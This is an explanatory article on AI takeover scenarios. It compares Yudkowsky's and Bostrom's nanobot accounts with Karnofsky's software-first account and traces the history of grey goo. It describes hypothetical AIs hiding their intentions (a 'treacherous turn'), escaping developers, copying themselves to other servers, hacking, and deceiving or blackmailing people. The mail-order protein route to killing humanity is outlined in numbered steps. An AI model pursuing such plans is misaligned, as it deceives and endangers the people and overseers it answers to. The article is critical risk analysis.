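# Nanobots and networked computers in AI takeover scenarios

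## What nanobot and software-first scenarios claim

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. It is not obvious how an AI could overpower several billion people and their armies, since it is a program running on computers. It has no hands, cannot legally own property, and stops when someone cuts the power.

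Accounts of how AI could take over often describe one of two scenarios. In a nanobot scenario, a very capable AI invents a new molecular technology, usually microscopic machines that copy themselves, and uses it to overpower humanity. In a software-first scenario, AI systems on networked computers rely on means that already exist or are close to existing, such as hacking, money, human helpers and conventional weapons. Other writers think neither approach would be enough for a takeover.

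Nanobot and software-first scenarios both concern whether AIs could take over, and leave aside why they would try. In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers only what would happen next. Comparing nanobots with hacking does not settle the separate and much larger dispute over whether an AI would ever form such a goal.

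### Takeover, extinction and decisive advantage

Each scenario attempts a threat model, a term from computer security for an account of who or what would cause harm, how, and what would stop it. Much of the practical interest is in the last part, which is easy to leave out. A government worried about stolen computing power would guard different things from one worried about mail-order proteins.

The actor in many of these accounts is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reason from it that a superintelligence would also excel at planning and persuasion, and so would probably find ways round people who tried to withhold resources from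 it. A critic can accept this and still doubt that skill at planning would give an AI physical power as quickly as the scenarios require.

An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity (its goals conflict with ours) and able to overpower us. It lists human takeover, by whoever controls the AI, as a separate risk. Karnofsky uses the word "defeat", which covers people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Elsewhere on Cold Takes, he describes a world "run by misaligned AI for ends of its own", as humans rather than other animals run it today. Most people might still be alive in that world.

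An AI could also cause extinction without taking over, by launching an attack that killed everyone and ended the AI as well by stopping the power stations. Some authors do not distinguish extinction from takeover. Swoboda and colleagues propose reading "existential risk" mainly as the risk of extinction, while noting that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias. The choice of definition changes what has to be shown. Evidence that some pathogen could kill everyone would bear directly on extinction, but would leave open whether any AI could run the world afterwards.

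In Bostrom's terms, a successful AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the holder may also have to be safe from any later attack by others.

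### What would count as a nanobot

A nanobot, in this debate, is a hypothetical machine about the size of a bacterium or smaller, built to a precise molecular design. Such machines would be made using molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build complex objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design specifies. Its central operation is mechanosynthesis, the making of chemical bonds by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. Nobody has built a general-purpose system of this kind, and *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found no scientific consensus on whether one is feasible even in principle.

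The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who did most to develop the idea, came to prefer a factory to a swarm. His desktop-sized "nanofactory" would take in simple molecules of common elements and assemble products from a data file, somewhat as a 3D printer does. According to GiveWell, his book *Nanosystems* proposes systems that would position molecules to about a tenth of a nanometre, assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours), and double their own stock of equipment in the same time. No such machine exists, but by calculation, doubling at that rate would turn one factory into roughly 400 within a day if energy and materials held out. This speed is why the technology attracts people looking for a fast route to power.

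Today's nanotechnology differs from the molecular nanotechnology that Drexler proposed. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers carbon nanotubes, the folding of DNA into designed shapes, and microscopes that can move single atoms. GiveWell distinguishes these from Drexler's proposal because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large objects. The fatty nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells are also unlike nanobots, since they have no motors and cannot copy themselves. GiveWell had encountered arguments that molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of none about the other kinds. Progress in nanomaterials or drug delivery is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that nanobots are near.

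Most nanobot scenarios also need a replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself from surrounding materials and energy. (Runaway replicators that consume the living world are called "grey goo".) Not every nanobot is a replicator. For example, a surgical nanobot could work inside an artery and then dissolve without copying itself. Replicators can also be natural. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that algae are already micron-wide, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day (*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

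In the same pages of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares blur the boundary between biotechnology and nanotechnology, which matters for sorting scenarios. They write that very small machines might count as either, or as something in between, depending on their scale, how closely they copy structures found in living things, and whether they need water to work. Elsewhere in the supplement they classify artificial ribosomes, synthetic versions of the cell's protein-making machinery, as molecular nanotechnology. An engineered virus is at the biological end of this range, and a diamond-like machine that works in dry air is at the other. The evidence that people could make such a virus is much stronger than the evidence that they could make such a machine.

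### Three tasks for any takeover

Whatever technology it uses, an AI that took over would have to accomplish three tasks.

An AI attempting a takeover would begin with, at most, the computers it runs on and whatever its operators let it use. It would need to gain more computing power, money or a substitute for it, and access to people or machines that can act in the physical world.

An AI attempting a takeover would have to overcome human resistance, ranging from an operator who notices something wrong and switches off a server to governments prepared to bomb data centres. It can postpone this by staying hidden or by making the consequences of an attack too severe for humans to risk. Karnofsky compares the second approach to the position of many small countries today.

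The AI would also have to keep its own hardware running without willing human labour. Chips fail, and data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts from long supply chains. According to an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or buried fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One reader replied that robots would soon be able to do these jobs, and suggested banning such robots so that computers would continue to need people. An AI could keep its hardware running without robots if it could deceive or coerce enough technicians.

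Extinction does not require the third task, so a scenario can be a convincing account of mass death and still explain little about takeover. Some critics also direct their strongest objections at this task. Swoboda and colleagues report an argument by Blake Richards and co-authors that an AI dependent on people for energy and chips would have reason to preserve them.

### The two scenarios in outline

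The standard nanobot scenario comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In it, a sufficiently capable AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a primitive nanofactory, which builds better machinery. That machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria", which are replicators made of stiff, diamond-like material that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast.

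Karnofsky's version of the software-first scenario assumes AIs about as capable as a skilled remote worker, rather than superintelligent ones. He argues that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies earn money, break into computer systems and recruit human allies by persuasion, threats or promises. These allies help them acquire an "AI headquarters", property where their servers are safe from shutdown, and there they build up enough force to defeat everyone else.

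On the three tasks, Karnofsky writes mostly about acquiring resources and surviving the early resistance, while Yudkowsky's short account is mostly about the killing. Yudkowsky's scenario meets the upkeep requirement only if the same machinery can also power, repair and replace the AI's computers. That would be true of a general-purpose nanofactory but not necessarily of a lethal microbe.

### Where a scenario starts and where it ends

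Software-first scenarios start with software and rely on it, but many end with a physical weapon, as the nanobot scenarios do. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, AIs at the headquarters might research bioweapons, have robots build military equipment, or take control of equipment belonging to others.

The nanobot scenario also starts on a computer, with an AI that uses an internet connection, sends an email and bribes someone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* with methods that would also fit Karnofsky's scenario: an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people for help, do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do, and take over robots. They add that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. *AGI Ruin* itself lists dangerous abilities that don't involve nanotechnology, such as building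 a smarter successor on hacked machines.

The decisive step determines whether a scenario is a nanobot scenario or a software-first one. If that step needs a molecular technology that nobody has and the AI must invent, it is a nanobot scenario. If existing or nearly existing means are enough, it is software-first. The AI's level of intelligence does not settle the matter, although superintelligence and nanobots usually appear together. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The AI is superintelligent but its weapon is biological, so the attack counts as software-first by this test, even though Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the nanobot example.

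"Nearly existing" is a matter of judgement, and some cases will stay arguable. The two kinds of scenario can also happen in sequence. AIs that had secured money, allies and a safe site could spend the next decade developing molecular machines. They would then build nanobots only after they had won, so doubts about nanobots would do little to weaken the account of how they won.

### Where the holders part

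The most basic disagreement is over whether such machines can be built. Yudkowsky thinks careful analysis has already shown that enough of the technology is physically attainable. Several of the scientists GiveWell interviewed found some form of it plausible but doubted important parts.

Even if nanobots are possible, an AI would have to turn a design into a working device, and people disagree about how much laboratory trial and error that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would need some physical experiments, but they don't expect the delay to hinder it much.

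Software-first scenarios face a different challenge, which is to show that an AI starting with only computers could win and then survive. Karnofsky thinks numbers and resources would be enough. Others think the AI would stall or be stopped long before it could do without human power plants, chip factories and repair crews.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, people notice nothing before they all die within the same second. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions also break out quickly after some warning.

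The last disagreement is over whether vivid scenarios inform readers or mislead them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the specific technologies in their book's ending speculative, and say it is safer to predict that a superintelligence would push close to the limits of physics. Readers may find the details absurd and never reach this broader claim, or find them gripping and accept it too easily.

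## How nanobots became part of the picture of AI risk

The nanobots in Yudkowsky's scenario come from Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* (1986), a book mostly about nanotechnology rather than AI. Drexler described "assemblers", tiny general-purpose machines that would do the building in molecular nanotechnology. He expected them to cure diseases and make goods very cheap, but he also devoted much of the book to how people might survive the assemblers.

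### Assemblers, grey goo and AI in 1986

Drexler started with the living cell, whose ribosomes make proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. He took ribosomes as proof that people could program molecular machines to build complex molecules. He also pointed to the T4 virus. Biologists had obtained working T4 viruses by mixing the virus's proteins and DNA in a test tube, where the parts drift in water until matching surfaces meet and stick. Drexler thought engineers could design proteins that would assemble themselves in the same way into motors, bearings and eventually tiny robot arms able to handle single molecules, then use those arms to build better machines out of tougher materials.

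The obstacle was designing proteins, because a protein's function depends on the shape it folds into, and in 1986 biochemists could not predict the shape of a long protein from its sequence. Drexler compared the problem to a jigsaw with no picture, whose pieces seem to fit in many wrong ways, and wrote that false starts "could consume many lifetimes". But he argued that engineers did not need to predict how natural proteins fold, since they could choose proteins that fold predictably. Machines could already make DNA to order, so on this account the main thing missing was skill at design, which a superintelligence would supply. The scenario of emailed DNA sequences in *AGI Ruin* follows Drexler's route from proteins to better machinery, with a much faster designer.

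Drexler gave AI a chapter and thought the two technologies would speed each other up. Automated engineering would help people design assemblers, and assemblers would build far faster computers for AI to run on. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword, focused on the computers, suggesting that once people could make the parts, they might assemble trillions of microscopic processors into intelligent machines. COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home computer users, repeated the book's warning about superhuman artificial thinking and "invisible machines" that could transform a solar system in days. In Minsky's version, people build the molecular machines first and use them to create AI, the reverse of the order in Yudkowsky's scenario.

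Grey goo takes up two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Elsewhere in the book, Drexler calculated how fast a replicator could multiply in a bottle of chemicals. If each replicator copied itself every 1,000 seconds, there would be over 68 billion after ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if the bottle did not run dry first. Grey goo is what might happen if the replicators could feed on the living world instead. Drexler imagined artificial plants with inedible leaves crowding out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduced the biosphere to dust within days. The name had little to do with colour or texture, and he used it to make the point that replicators might beat all other life in an evolutionary contest and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

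### Public alarm

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He recalled that Drexler's book had at first made him feel calm about the future, but that conversations with physicists had then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that electronic components made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", though nobody had achieved it by 2020.

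Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large, protected programmes. Later AI scenarios rely on a similar idea, since a superintelligence would have abundant knowledge. But Joy feared terrorists, armies and careless researchers, and wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

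He did worry that intelligent machines might replace humanity by outcompeting it. He expected molecular electronics to help produce such machines by making computers a million times more powerful by 2030. Like Minsky, he saw nanotechnology as a way to get AI. His essay treats runaway nanomachines and superior robots as related but separate dangers, in which the robots could replace humanity without grey goo.

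Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and he thought replication on a network could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network service. He considered damage in the physical world the greater risk. Someone who finds Karnofsky's scenario plausible has to reject this view, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Joy was writing about programs that copy themselves out of control, while Karnofsky's copies are workers that can earn money and recruit people who can act in the physical world.

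Joy's essay prompted the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas to calculate how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. But fiction gave the public a picture of the threat. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and, according to University of Toronto Magazine, "infect" people and cause them to melt.

In Britain the alarm became a matter for government. Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies possibilités et incertitudes*, a report for the French embassy in London, wrote that Prince Charles had raised the possibility of grey goo destroying life on Earth after reading Crichton's novel. But in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004, the prince denied ever having used the expression "grey goo" and said he did not believe self-replicating robots would devour the planet. The press had taken up the subject, and a scientist writing in *Physics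 World* complained that hardly a week passed without another scare story or the announcement of a breakthrough.

That scientist belonged to a working group of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, whose independent study the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had requested. Its report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to limit people's exposure to them. The working group considered self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators, but it did not settle whether such machines are possible, which Drexler was then disputing with the chemist Richard Smalley.

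### Drexler's case against his own scenario

By 2004 Drexler thought that grey goo had damaged the discussion of nanotechnology. That June, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper called "Safe exponential manufacturing". Exponential manufacturing uses production systems that can quickly and cheaply expand their own capacity. Early proposals had assumed this would take small machines that copy themselves, because Drexler had begun from a biological model. He and Phoenix argued that a nanofactory could be just as productive without them.

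In such a factory, fixed machines make very small parts and pass them along to be joined into larger ones, as conveyor belts and assembly robots do. The machines cannot move about, live off natural materials or gradually mutate. *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), the Foresight Institute's announcement of the paper, compared a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Drexler had founded the institute, so the announcement was not an independent account of the work, but the engineering point is easy to follow. The machines need a special feedstock and an external power supply, so they could not keep running in the wild.

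Phoenix and Drexler wrote that people could build runaway replicators, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments should prohibit anything resembling them. In an Institute of Physics press release, carried by ScienceBlog as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays grey goo myth*, Phoenix said that runaway replication would come only from deliberate and difficult engineering, "not an accident". Both were more worried about weapons that do not copy themselves, which a nanofactory could make in enormous quantities. They expected these weapons to be easier to build and more likely to attract funding, and thought the danger should be treated as an arms control problem.

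In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a short article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) explained what he would have done differently. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. But he would have chosen a "less appealingly alliterative term" than "grey goo", and he suspected that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have introduced the desktop factory sooner, so that readers pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology under economic and military competition.

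### From accident to plan

In the popular form of grey goo, someone makes a mistake and self-replicating machines replicate out of control. The AI version in *AGI Ruin* also involves self-replicating machines, but an AI designs them, arranges for a person to make the first ones and decides when they kill.

The argument that nobody would have a motive to build a replicator that lives in the wild is much weaker if the builder is an AI trying to overpower humanity. Phoenix and Drexler could reasonably say that no manufacturer would go to such trouble when a factory would be cheaper and safer, but the AI would have a reason to. Human attackers might have one too, as Joy had pointed out, but most of them would not want to destroy the biosphere they live in, which an AI might not need.

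The scenario also depends less on coincidence if a designer intends it. To become grey goo by accident, a factory part would have to turn out able to feed, move and survive outdoors, although its makers had given it none of these abilities. A designer who wanted these abilities could try to build them in. Safety rules for manufacturers guard against carelessness and would do little to stop someone determined to break them.

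In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler argued that non-replicating weapons would be easier to make than replicating ones. The same comparison would apply to an AI, which would have little reason to design an airborne replicator if a simpler weapon would do. One plausible reason to choose replicators anyway is that they would spread by themselves, which would matter to an AI with no army or transport. This helps explain why Yudkowsky chose them for his scenario, but it doesn't show that an AI would have to use them.

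The AI version of the scenario depends on a superintelligence. Grey goo required only that people develop assemblers, over any number of decades, and then make a mistake. The AI version requires a machine so much better than human engineers that it could do most of that development by itself, without anyone noticing, and that would also choose to use the result against people. Anyone who doubts that such an AI is coming can dismiss the scenario without having an opinion about the chemistry. The chemistry is also no easier than before, and if stiff molecular machines cannot work in the open air, an AI cannot make them work there.

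Yudkowsky once feared nanotechnology more than AI. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In the 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky then expected the technology to cause human extinction by default, and saw the rapid development of superintelligence as the way to prevent it. In the same early writing, Yudkowsky remarked that a short message from the future could specify a protein that would give people nanotechnology overnight. In a 2008 book chapter on AI risk, he replaced the message from the future with a superintelligence.

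His predicted date was wrong, which is fair evidence that he misjudged how fast nanotechnology was moving. The error is weaker evidence against the later scenario, which does not depend on human progress in the field. It is some reason to doubt his confidence that the remaining steps are short, because he also thought so in 1999.

Drexler also turned to AI, arguing in his 2019 report *Reframing superintelligence* that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each built for a limited task, instead of a single agent pursuing its own goals. On that view, people might get superhuman help with molecular design without creating an AI that would try to use the results against them. They would still have to worry about how other people used those results, a concern he had raised in 2004.

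### A story for the public, and a vanishing category

Many people outside the field learned of the idea that an AI might use nanobots against humanity from Tim Urban's blog *Wait But Why*. His two-part 2015 essay on the AI revolution includes a story about Turry, an AI that a small company builds to write handwritten notes. Turry asks for more data to learn from, and the engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. Some weeks later, people all over the world start to choke, and by the end of the day humanity is extinct. Turry then uses tiny assemblers to start turning the planet into more notes.

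Urban later explains that Turry used her hour online to break into computer systems and trick hundreds of people into carrying out parts of her plan, including sending DNA to laboratories that would unknowingly start producing self-replicating nanobots. She also copied herself to other servers in case someone destroyed the original. Almost everything before the nanobots would fit a software-first scenario, but readers are more likely to remember the nanobots.

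While this picture spread, nanotechnology was disappearing from lists of dangers in its own right. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, and published the answers as the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They asked how likely various dangers were to kill large numbers of people before 2100. These were the median answers for nanotechnology and AI:

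| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The typical respondent thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe. Respondents considered nanotechnology accidents, such as the "grey goo" described in newspapers, much less likely, which fits what Phoenix and Drexler had been arguing. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on the numbers. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a track record.

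Twelve years later, in *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that various risks would cause an existential catastrophe over the following century. He gave AI that is not aligned with human values 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. He discussed nanotechnology briefly but gave it no separate estimate, so any danger it poses on its own falls under "other" human-made risks, to which he gave 1 in 50 altogether. The RAND Corporation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), prepared for the US government, has chapters on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but none on nanotechnology.

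Nanobots probably get less room in lists of risks because AI advanced quickly while assemblers did not, and people who compile these lists give more room to what seems to be coming. The change does not mean that scientists have found nanobots to be impossible. The way risks are classified has also changed. If an AI killed everyone with nanobots, Ord's table would count the deaths under AI.

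## The case for nanotechnology as a minimum estimate of AI power

Yudkowsky and Soares use nanotechnology to estimate the least that a superintelligence could do. They do not claim to know that an AI would use nanobots. They argue that if people can already describe one technology that would let its owner overpower everyone else, a much better thinker should be able to find that technology or a better one. Bostrom tells a similar story about how an AI might win, though he relies less on nanotechnology.

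### Three versions of the scenario

Yudkowsky (2008) described the scenario in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection from Oxford University Press. The steps have also circulated without the rest of the chapter, for instance in the forum comment *Here is an example of a way that something could kill everyone*:

1. The AI learns enough about protein folding to write DNA sequences for proteins that will do particular jobs together.
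2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order, some of which already advertised a 72-hour turnaround.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives someone into mixing the vials that arrive by courier.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that works in water and, like a ribosome, follows instructions from outside. The instructions might be patterns of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
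5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology that copies itself.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week once the AI had solved protein folding. The AI would spend much of that week waiting for laboratories and couriers. If it thought a million times faster than a person, it would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week, and he suggested it might find a better plan than his. If one route failed, the AI would try another. He compared the method to breaking into a computer by combining several weaknesses that would not be enough individually.

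In the chapter, the AI aims for "rapid infrastructure", Yudkowsky's term for the means to act on the physical world on a large scale without waiting for people. Molecular nanotechnology would qualify because it operates quickly and because atoms are precise, readily available parts. Yudkowsky allowed that other technologies might qualify too.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also advised anyone designing a safe AI to assume that it will have absolute power, because a design that would hurt people under that assumption is faulty even if the AI never becomes that powerful. This advice is easier to defend than a forecast, since engineers routinely test for loads they don't expect. But a reader can accept it as a safety margin and still think it very unlikely that an AI could get nanotechnology in a week.

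Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, puts more emphasis on concealment. He describes an AI that hides its real intentions until it is too strong for anyone to resist, and calls its change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". His sixth chapter places this in a longer sequence, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group guide, summarises in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate and escaping from its developers if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they cannot interfere.

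Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at the skill than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with the technology research superpower can therefore out-invent everyone else by definition, but whether any AI would reach that level is a separate question.

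Bostrom treats nanotechnology as one product of such research. He repeats Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario and suggests that an AI could spread a few replicators around the world beforehand, too thinly for anyone to detect, and have them multiply and attack at a set time. His conclusion doesn't depend on these details. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on the chapter, quotes him as reaching it "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that a superintelligence would adopt. He does assume that the AI has no intellectual peers and that people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

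Bostrom also worried about how humans might use nanotechnology. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), the nanotechnology risks that troubled him most were arms races and the deliberate release of self-replicating machines. Forethought lists nanotechnology, along with bioweapons and drone swarms, among the dangers other than AI takeover that very rapid AI progress might bring. So people whose arguments don't depend on nanobots still take the technology seriously, although their concern is not evidence that anyone could build it.

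The scenario in *AGI Ruin* follows the 2008 chapter closely up to the first crude factory. The 2008 version ends with an AI that could rearrange the solar system unopposed, while the 2022 version also describes how the machines would spread and kill. Yudkowsky also answered earlier critics who had asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. He remarked that people raise this objection less often since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes.

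He has a point, because the critics named a specific obstacle and ordinary computers then overcame much of it. But AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, while the scenario needs entirely new proteins that assemble themselves into a programmable machine. AlphaFold 2 also learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no such collection exists for nanofactories.

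### One technology for all three tasks

An AI attempting a takeover has to gain resources, overcome resistance and keep its own hardware running. Yudkowsky favors nanotechnology as an example partly because it would help with all three at once.

His AI starts with only an internet connection, enough money for a laboratory order, and one helper. A few vials of protein are far too little material to defeat an army, but replication would supply the rest. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram doubled every hour, its descendants would weigh about a tonne after sixty hours, provided they never ran short of energy or raw materials. The AI would not need to capture factories or buy land first, because the machines would copy themselves wherever they found sunlight and air.

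The AI would mostly avoid human resistance. In *AGI Ruin* and in Bostrom's account, people do not know they are under attack until the attack succeeds. In the 2008 chapter, the AI relies more on speed. Once it has rapid infrastructure, it can act faster than people can think, so it might win even if someone noticed.

Yudkowsky's scenario requires the machines to keep the AI running as well as kill people. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that microscopic replicators could combine to build large structures such as power plants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, argues more broadly in *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). MIRI expects any period in which the AI depends on human labour to be brief, partly because people will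 already have handed AI systems much of their infrastructure, and partly because the AI could pay or manipulate people into building it something better. Bostrom's four-phase scenario does not specify how the AI's computers would keep running after a strike.

A scenario that relies on one technology is short, but one technical failure can undermine several of its steps. For instance, if replicators doubled every month instead of every hour, the AI would be short of material for both weapons and power plants, and people would have time to find the replicators.

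### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky calls his scenario a "lower-bound model". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A superintelligence would find ways to achieve its goals that work at least as well as the best ways people can describe.
2. Molecular nanotechnology is physically possible, and an AI that had it could overcome all opposition.
3. So a superintelligence would have at least one option as decisive as molecular nanotechnology.

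The argument depends mostly on the claim about what a superintelligence would find. *AGI Ruin* begins with an even stronger version of this claim, that a sufficiently capable AI with a moderately good connection to the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overpowering capabilities. It then introduces nanotechnology as "the concrete example I usually use", which serves as a minimum estimate of what such an AI could do.

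If chemists proved that nanofactories cannot work, the minimum would drop to the next most effective plan that anyone can describe, and Yudkowsky would still expect a superintelligence to have something at least that good. MIRI already offers a lower minimum. It argues that an AI that could only match what biology does could still displace humanity by covertly spreading deadly pathogens and designing organisms to replace human workers. On this view, ruling out nanobots would change the AI's methods but not the outcome.

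However, the argument would then need another decisive example. An AI whose options are at least as good as the best plan people can describe is guaranteed to win only if that plan would work. Someone who rejects nanobots and every other route proposed so far could consistently accept that a superintelligence would out-plan everyone and still deny that it could take over. Yudkowsky would probably answer that there must be decisive technologies nobody has thought of yet. That may well be true, but it is a further claim about how much remains to be invented, which the lower-bound argument does not establish.

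The argument also requires that an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology from its actual starting position before anyone stopped it. This doesn't follow from physics permitting the technology. An engineer in 1900 could have described a physically possible rocket to the Moon, but even a far cleverer engineer could not have launched it that month, because nobody yet made the necessary fuels, alloys and electronics.

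Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that physical possibility does not necessarily mean that early smarter-than-human AIs could build the technology. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because the problem "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge". Their argument depends on this guess about how engineering works as much as on any calculation about molecules. A reader who thinks that inventing things consists mainly of building them, watching them fail and trying again will set the minimum much lower.

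Some critics dispute the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected when Bostrom compared humans facing a superintelligence to a mouse facing a human. Davis asked whether humans might be more like a mouse facing an elephant. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. He added that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without giving any animal power comparable to that of humans.

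One member of the reading group replied that early humans spread across the planet while chimpanzees did not, which suggests that a small mental difference can matter enormously. Another argued that intelligence alone does not give extreme power, and that the huge rise in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years came from accumulated culture and knowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that raw intelligence is enough, but it is less reassuring about AI, because an AI trained on human writing would start with much of that culture and knowledge.

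### Living cells as proof that small machines can work

The supplement's essay on nanotechnology defends the physical side of the argument, starting with biology. Algae are solar-powered replicators that, like all other living things, build their proteins with ribosomes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ribosomes are essentially the same in porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria, so one kind of factory, given different instructions, has produced parts as different as wings and quills.

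Ribosomes can also help make things that are not protein. For example, cells use proteins to guide calcium and phosphorus into place as bone. Other proteins are machines in a fairly literal sense. Kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. ATP synthase, which supplies cells with chemical energy, contains a rotor that spins like a water wheel as protons flow through it.

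Human bodies are full of tiny programmable machines, which is strong evidence that such machines are possible in general. It is weaker evidence for the stiff, dry machines that Drexler proposed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to early aviation. Birds showed inventors that flight was possible, and engineers eventually built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as any bird at more than ten times the speed. But birds alone would not have shown that aircraft could do so much better. To argue from algae to nanobots, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why engineers could improve on cells.

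### Why evolution might have missed better designs

Microbes have been competing for billions of years, so if much tougher replicators are possible, it is odd that none has evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that natural selection is a poor designer in several respects.

Selection is slow. They calculate that a mutation that improves reproductive success by 3 percent, a large advantage, would take about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and would have only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. (Their figure for a population of one million, 2,763 generations, seems to be a mistake, because their formula gives about 920.) Selection can also work only with accidental changes to existing bodies, so it cannot redesign the vertebrate eye from scratch. The nerves in that eye sit in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot.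 Octopuses evolved eyes separately and happened to get the nerves behind, so they have no blind spot.

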